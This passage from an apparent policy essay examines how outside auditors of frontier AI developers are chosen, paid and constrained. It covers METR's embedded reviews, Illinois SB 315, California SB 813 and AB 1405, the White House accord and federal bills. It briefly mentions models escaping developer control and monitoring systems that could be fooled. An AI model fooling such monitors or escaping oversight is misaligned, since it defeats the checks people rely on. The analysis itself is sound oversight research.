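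He also objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is right about access, but a bank that locks out its supervisor breaks the law, whereas an AI company that ends a voluntary arrangement faces some bad publicity.

In the earlier inequality, F is the value of what an evaluator keeps by pleasing its client. For METR, F no longer includes fees, but it still includes access, which METR needs for most of its assessments and probably for some of its fundraising. A penalty for false reports would do little about this pressure, because an evaluator can give in to it without reporting anything false. It might choose a milder word, or leave a doubtful case out of the summary, to avoid a quarrel before the next visit.

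Even so, an evaluator with access can lose a lot of independence and still be more useful than an outsider with none. Suppose an embedded team would find 60% of a developer's serious problems and an outsider using the public product would find 20%. The embedded team could suppress up to two-thirds of what it found, and the public would still learn at least as much from it as from the outsider. METR based its criticism of the monitoring on examples that no outsider had, which suggests that access is a large advantage.

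The calculation leaves out false reassurance. People are more reassured when six insiders with company laptops report nothing than when an outsider finds nothing, because they sensibly assume that the outsider couldn't see much. A compromised insider can therefore do harm that an uninformed outsider can't, especially if a developer cites the insider's presence as a reason not to have a regulator.

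So far METR has not behaved like a captured evaluator. It publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic gave it more access later that year. That is encouraging about both organizations, but neither has yet faced a severe test in these reviews, since METR agreed with Anthropic on the main question in both of its autumn reviews. Nobody knows what would happen if, a week before a planned launch worth billions of dollars, METR concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

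OpenAI's program shows that a developer can limit what evaluators find without expelling them, by promising broad access and then agreeing to less, or by letting a short contract run out. Transluce's published terms don't cover what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. They include a more complete assessment planned for early 2027, with details still open. Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so it will probably be finishing its first report while negotiating the terms of the second, and those negotiations would be hard to ignore while writing.

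Working with several developers at once makes an evaluator less dependent on any of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. It designed the exercise to be repeated, so a company that dropped out of the next round would be conspicuous. The companies still approved which private information METR could disclose, so working with several of them helps more with the threat of losing access than with redaction.

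A developer could commit by contract to a fixed period of access, with several months' notice before ending it, and let the evaluator publish its findings to date if the developer cut the work short. An independent official could rule on disputed redactions, and a public authority could receive the unredacted report, so that the company's board wouldn't be the only reader able to act on it. Neutral assignment, as in the clearinghouse proposal, would also stop developers from choosing the evaluators they find easiest to work with. A developer that intends to keep its promises would lose little by agreeing to these terms, but unless the law requires access, it could still decline to sign the next contract.

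## US laws and proposals on who may audit AI developers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on July 6, 2026, will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028. No other state has such a rule. California passed two laws in September that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. At the federal level, the leading companies have promised to use auditors, and Congress hasn't decided whether those auditors should need a license.

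### What an Illinois auditor will check

SB 315's audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and New York use nearly the same thresholds in laws that require safety frameworks and incident reports but no audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first threshold is based on computing rather than the model's abilities, so a developer that used less computing to train an equally dangerous model could stay outside the act.

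Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and must also assess the developer's internal controls.

The developer therefore writes much of the standard for its own audit, unlike UL, which writes requirements for other companies' products. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover but leaves the thresholds to the developer. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards once a model gives a beginner any useful help with a dangerous virus, and another promises them only once the model can guide a beginner through the whole process. Releasing the same model without those safeguards could put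 the first company in breach but not the second. Since breaking its own framework violates the act, a developer has a reason to promise less. Outsiders can at least compare the published frameworks and criticize weak ones.

The act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The auditor checks compliance with the section that contains this ban, and might reasonably decide that it can't judge a reassuring statement without testing the model. But the ban doesn't apply to statements the developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a less ambitious auditor could just ask to see those grounds.

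### Who may do the audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out its requirements for auditors in a few lines. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results.

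The competence test is easier to meet than it sounds, because the only kind of experience it specifies is hiring experts. A firm could cite two suitable consultants it hired for an earlier job. No one approves the auditor in advance, so the developer first judges whether the auditor qualifies. The attorney general could later argue in court that the audit didn't count.

SB 315 doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer surely counts, but other ties are less clear. Apollo offers a monitoring product that a developer might buy, and an accounting firm may earn much more from installing a developer's software for its clients than from auditing the developer. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with this problem in company auditing by listing services that an auditor may not sell to its client. SB 315 has no such list and doesn't limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor.

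The rule on payment is also narrow. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, the developer can't withhold this year's fee because of a harsh report, but it can hire another auditor next year. The act doesn't restrict that choice, and future business makes up most of F in the earlier inequality.

In Illinois, the auditor's report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes. International rules don't let certifiers recommend specific solutions, and an Illinois auditor that recommends them could end up judging its own suggestions a year later.

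### Access, redactions and fines

Illinois gives auditors a legal right to the kind of access that METR and Apollo have had to negotiate. The developer must provide all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few records, making it hard for anyone to check later whether the audit was careful.

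Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must explain them as far as it safely can. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency can request access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact what they see. The act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

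When METR did work at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The same could happen under the Illinois law, and the regulator wouldn't see the redacted evidence either. But the law requires the report to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents.

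A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Levi and colleagues. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, set the same maximums, applied them only to developers, and ruled out private lawsuits under the act. Illinois therefore has no specific power to fine or exclude an auditor that does a bad audit.

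### Is there anyone to hire?

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators in May that companies "cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist". It argued that nobody certifies auditors of frontier models and that there is no agreed method. It asked the legislature to drop the audit requirement or first commission a study of whether the necessary standards and evaluators exist. It also objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the final version of SB 315 doesn't impose that ban on developers.

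In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a Chicago Tribune column reprinted in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski praise the legislature but similarly say that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". They cofounded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if such a profession developed. In their view, the big accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written framework but haven't worked out how to combine that with expertise in frontier models. They add that evaluation laboratories have the expertise but don't do compliance audits, and that many have research relationships with the developers.

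The column overstates the act by saying that it forbids those relationships. The act bars a financial interest, and a research partnership in which no money changes hands may not be one. METR is a borderline case because it takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free tokens that others have to pay for.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Its opponents included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the opponents' argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. It also reports that New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but that the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Anthropic and OpenAI had less to fear from the Illinois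 requirement than some of their competitors did, since both already worked with outside evaluators and the law would make their rivals pay for audits too.

NetChoice's objection is stronger about standards than about the supply of auditors. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 person-weeks. If ten companies meet both thresholds, ten audits of that size would take 270 person-weeks, which six people could complete in a year. Full compliance audits might need several times as much work, but even 30 people is a small number for the accounting and evaluation industries to find by 2028. The act also lets an auditor contract with specialists, so an accounting firm could lead the audit and hire people who know how to test models.

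Eighteen months may not be enough to settle the standards. Accountants usually take "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which give no guidance on whether a company has done enough to keep its model from helping to make a weapon. Two competent auditors could read the same framework and internal records and disagree about whether the developer had "substantially complied" without either breaking a rule. SB 315 does not name anyone to write the missing standards, so the first auditors will have to write their own, and each developer will choose which auditor's standards apply to it.

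### SB 813, from a liability shield to state designation

An amended version of California's SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), proposed that the attorney general designate private AI regulators, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit its own plan for reducing risks. Once designated, it would certify models that met its requirements and withdraw certificates from models that stopped meeting them.

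Certification would have been valuable to developers mainly because it gave them an affirmative defense in court. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that the model was certified at the time. A company that buys a certificate for this purpose has little reason to pay for a strict one if a court will accept a lenient one. Several private bodies, each with its own requirements, would have competed for developers' business, which would have put considerable pressure on them to be lenient.

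The next version gave developers weaker protection from lawsuits. The certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could still have won a lawsuit by proving otherwise. The attorney general would also have set minimum requirements for the private bodies and rules on their conflicts of interest.

A later rewrite of SB 813 removed the presumption, gave a new state commission the power to designate the private bodies, and renamed them independent verification organizations (IVOs). In subsequent versions, the commission would develop standards for assessing AI systems and decide which auditors qualified as IVOs. Legislators finally replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, and the bill became law in that form on September 9, 2026.

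A small part of the liability shield remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the jury its audit, and the injured person can argue that the audit missed the problem. This is much better for victims than either earlier version, and it still gives careful developers some credit.

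### An IVO can write its own test

The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider existing standards but doesn't have to choose one for IVOs to use. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. The law defines an IVO partly by its expertise in identifying the metrics and methods used in its assessments.

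So an IVO may both write a standard and sell assessments against it. For example, an evaluator could apply with a private set of 500 hacking tasks, be designated based on its staff and methods, and then charge developers to be tested on those tasks. The law doesn't require it to let rivals use them. By contrast, OSHA accepts only test standards developed through a broad consensus process, and any recognized laboratory can test to them. The commission in the earlier versions of SB 813 could have produced similar standards for AI.

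Supporters of IVOs, such as Fathom, would probably welcome this freedom because they expect competition to keep private standards current. A single state standard might well be out of date by the time the agency finished it. But competition rewards better tests only if customers want them, and a developer buying an assessment of itself may prefer an easier one. Before designating IVOs, the agency could reduce this risk by comparing how the same model does on several candidates' tests.

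The IVOs' annual reports won't help much. Each report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes to its governance, its funding or the information in its application. It doesn't have to state how many systems the IVO assessed or how many fell short, so an IVO could go five years without finding a serious fault and never have to disclose that.

Developers will also have input on the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know which tests are easy to game. Because their employers are rivals, they may object to a rule that favors one company, but that rivalry gives them no reason to object to a rule that makes assessment easier for every company.

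SB 813's payment rules resemble those in Illinois. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the outcome. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free of the developer's control and can manage its conflicts of interest. The agency can later suspend or drop an IVO for reasons including conflicts, poor records, misleading statements and lapses in cybersecurity. Suspension lets the agency act against an IVO without having to put it out of business. That option might have made the accreditor ACICS easier to discipline.

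It's uncertain whether specialists such as METR can become IVOs. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts "covered" audits. An earlier version described these as audits of whether an AI system met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements. The enacted version describes them as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition suits an accounting firm better than an organization that tests what models can do. Under another clause, however, an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will have to reconcile this clause with the definition. If it reads the definition strictly, it could exclude the evaluators who know most about frontier models.

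No developer has to hire an IVO, but Illinois may give some of them a reason to. A company subject to SB 315 needs an auditor with demonstrated competence, and designation by California would be good evidence of that competence. However, California's deadline for publishing its criteria is the same day that the audit duty in Illinois begins, so the first Illinois auditors will probably start work before California has designated anyone.

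### AB 1405 and the registry

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, applies to everyone who conducts covered audits, whether or not they seek designation. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered audits in the state.

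Registration works like a license in that respect, but the agency doesn't check whether applicants are competent. An auditor submits its name and contact details, any accreditations, a description of itself in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. It must explain the basis for any claims about how accurate or reliable its methods are, and may redact trade secrets. The agency then gives it a registration number, which must appear on all advertising for covered audits. The agency must state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but a customer who sees the number in an advertisement may never see that statement.

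California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This wording avoids the problem NetChoice saw in Illinois. An auditor's report must state what the auditor didn't assess and where it lacked evidence or access. Apollo considers the right to report such gaps essential and had to negotiate for it with OpenAI. But the California report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

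The auditor must keep the documents behind its results for ten years, so an investigator could check a disputed audit years later. It also must not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the state or punish them for doing so. For example, if a partner removes a serious finding to keep a client, the junior auditor who made the finding can report the removal.

### Who may move between auditor and developer

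AB 1405 forbids a covered audit if the auditor has an interest or relationship, other than reasonable pay for the audit, that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An auditor also may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. AIUC helps clients repair their agents before it tests them, so the rule might bar those tests if the help counted as material work of this kind, although the tests might not be covered audits.

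Earlier drafts had stricter rules on changing jobs. An auditor couldn't take a job at a company within 12 months of finishing an audit of it. A later draft also barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before the audit.

The enacted law dropped the first ban. People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client during the audit, but they can apply the day after it ends. This leaves them a temptation to soften their findings, which the draft would have largely removed. A researcher who hopes to triple her salary at an AI company knows, even before she applies, that a severe report might hurt her chances. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for this reason.

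The second ban remains in a narrower form. An audit firm may not assign someone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months if that person had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit. For example, an engineer who built the company's safety controls could not join an audit of them, but a former payroll manager could. The change is sensible because many people with the right skills work at AI companies, and a ban on all former employees would exclude some who have no stake in the result.

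There was a similar argument for dropping the first ban. Good researchers might refuse to become auditors if every audit barred them from working for one of the few employers in the field for a year. A better compromise would have been to keep the 12-month wait for people who lead an audit or sign its report, because they have the most influence over the wording and are easy to identify.

### The accountants' exemption

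Licensed accountants must register, but they can follow their profession's independence rules instead of AB 1405's. They can also write reports in their usual form if the reports cover the required subjects. To use the exemption, they must comply with California's accountancy law and with the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

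The exemption spares accountants from following two sets of rules that mostly overlap, and an accountant who breaks the profession's rules can lose a license. But it also replaces the requirement that an audit team have any specialized expertise the job calls for. The accountants' code requires professional competence in general terms and wasn't written mainly with AI in mind. In effect, California has let the AICPA write the independence rules for many of the people who will perform AI audits, even though it promotes these audits and has a commercial interest in them as AIUC's partner in selling combined assurance for AI agents.

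Enforcement also differs between specialist firms and accountants. If a specialist firm violates AB 1405, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation. Removal is a serious penalty because the firm can no longer sell covered audits. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board knows how to judge whether an accountant kept proper records, but it may need outside help to judge whether the accountant should have noticed that a developer's monitoring system could be fooled.

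AB 1405 sets no fines of its own. Its enforcement section covers only registered auditors, so it doesn't specify what happens to someone who sells audits without registering. California's laws on unfair business practices may apply, but an unregistered auditor should not be harder to punish than a registered one.

Virginia has been more cautious. Its HB 797 orders a study of licensing, which is close to what NetChoice wanted from Illinois. The study would be worth waiting for if it compared several evaluators' results on the same system. If it only collects opinions, Virginia will learn more from the first Illinois audit reports.

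### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the aims their developers intend.

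Each company is also to work with an "independent external auditor", which will assess whether the controls are working (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A board committee at each company will evaluate the reports of its internal and external auditors. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these commitments binding later.

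The published accounts of the accord include no criteria for who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. OpenAI could presumably name METR, an accounting firm or a consulting company that already works for it, and claim to have kept its promise. Even the short list of conditions in SB 315 would rule out some of the worst choices, such as a firm that owns shares in the developer.

The board committee is a useful addition, but the AI accord, as reported, gives it the job of reading the auditor's reports, whereas under Sarbanes-Oxley a similar committee hires the company's auditor. If executives still choose the auditor, the committee may receive a lenient report without knowing that a stricter evaluator was available.

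Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and suggested that a committee of about ten people might watch over "the whole enterprise". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability and regulation. The accord does little to stop a developer from hiring a weak auditor, but it may still push developers to hire one, because any that didn't would have to explain why its rivals had.

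### Federal bills: licensed or unlicensed evaluators

The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department, according to Kalkar and colleagues' November paper on designing IVOs. The bill would make audits compulsory, as Illinois does, and would control assessors more strictly than California does.

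The bill would also give assessors more incidents to look into. Under one part of the Illinois act, stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury. The definition in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) has no such condition, so it would cover the theft of a model that had not yet been used to hurt anyone. An assessor can learn a lot from such a theft, since it shows that the developer's security failed.

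Anthropic has been circulating a different bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. They may have meant the FRONTIER AI Act, and licensing is one of the clearest differences between that bill and Anthropic's draft.

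Without licensing, a new company of eight people who are unusually good at making models misbehave could begin assessing developers at once, but so could a group with an impressive website and no relevant skills. With licensing, both would have to wait for the Commerce Department, which would need criteria to tell them apart. If it relied on years in business or the number of certified staff, it might reject both and leave the work to large firms. A practical test that asked applicants to find planted flaws would be fairer to the talented newcomers. Licensing therefore depends on a good test, but without licensing, the government would have to rely on developers to turn the incompetent group away.

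Anthropic has an interest in this question because it would be one of the companies choosing evaluators. That doesn't make its position wrong, and it has invited closer scrutiny than most developers have. Its draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. A broad version could cancel Illinois's compulsory audits, the only ones in the country, before the first one took place.

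SB 315 already provides a less drastic way to avoid duplication. Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements, including those for independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then follow the federal rules instead, but breaking them also violates the Illinois act. The FRONTIER AI Act might qualify if Congress passed it. The White House accord almost certainly would not, because it lacks the incident reporting rules that Illinois also expects.

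### What happens when an auditor misses something

These measures differ most in how they would deal with a bad auditor.

| Measure | Must developers hire an assessor? | Who decides that it qualifies? | What can the government do if it is careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer, at first | Nothing specific under the act |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | Suspend or end its designation |
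| California AB 1405 | No | Nobody; auditors register | Remove it from the registry, or refer it to the attorney general |
| White House accord | Promised, with no enforcement | Not stated | Nothing specific |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | Commerce Department | Presumably withdraw its license |

Suppose an auditor spends two weeks in March 2029 reading a developer's documents and reports that the developer has substantially complied with SB 315. In April the developer updates its model, and one of the safeguards described in those documents stops working. Criminals discover this in June and use the model to attack a hospital's computers.

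Under the Illinois act, the attorney general could sue the developer for breaking its framework or failing to report an incident that the law covers. Readers could see from the published report's methods that the auditor had tested nothing. But the auditor could go on to audit other developers, and the next review of this one might not begin until 2030. Kalkar and colleagues would want a new review after the April update. The Illinois audit covers the company's compliance, so it doesn't become worthless as soon as a model changes. Still, someone who read "substantially complied" in May could easily have thought it described the model then in use.

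The act requires the developer to publish a new report whenever it releases a substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders were involved. A developer that involved no outsiders can comply by stating that. Because the developer's own framework describes when a modification counts as substantial, an update that broke a safeguard without anyone noticing might not trigger a report.

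California's laws would be more useful against the auditor. If the work was a covered audit, AB 1405 would have required the auditor to list what it hadn't assessed, and the agency could investigate after a complaint. But the developer's customers might never have seen the list, because the law doesn't require the developer to share it. If the auditor was also an IVO, the agency could suspend its designation. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a second assessment would come within six months, which might still be too late for the hospital.

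The Center for Democracy and Technology warned about systems that protect AI companies more than people. The plan that first turned SB 813 into an AI bill would have created such a system. Under that plan, the hospital could have lost its lawsuit because a private body had certified the model. The enacted version lets the developer mention an audit in court but doesn't make the audit a defense. The accord carries a similar but milder risk, because a company could tell the public that an independent auditor had reviewed its controls when only its board had received the report.

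Both states let developers choose their auditors, which the proposed clearinghouse would change, and neither requires a second evaluator to repeat any audits. The EU's AI Act also lets providers choose their notified bodies, but a public authority must approve those bodies first. California could set stricter approval standards without passing another law, because SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency write the criteria for designation. The agency could require applicants to find planted flaws in a test model and to agree that another IVO may recheck a random sample of their work. Its list of designated evaluators would then be useful to developers looking for an auditor in Illinois.
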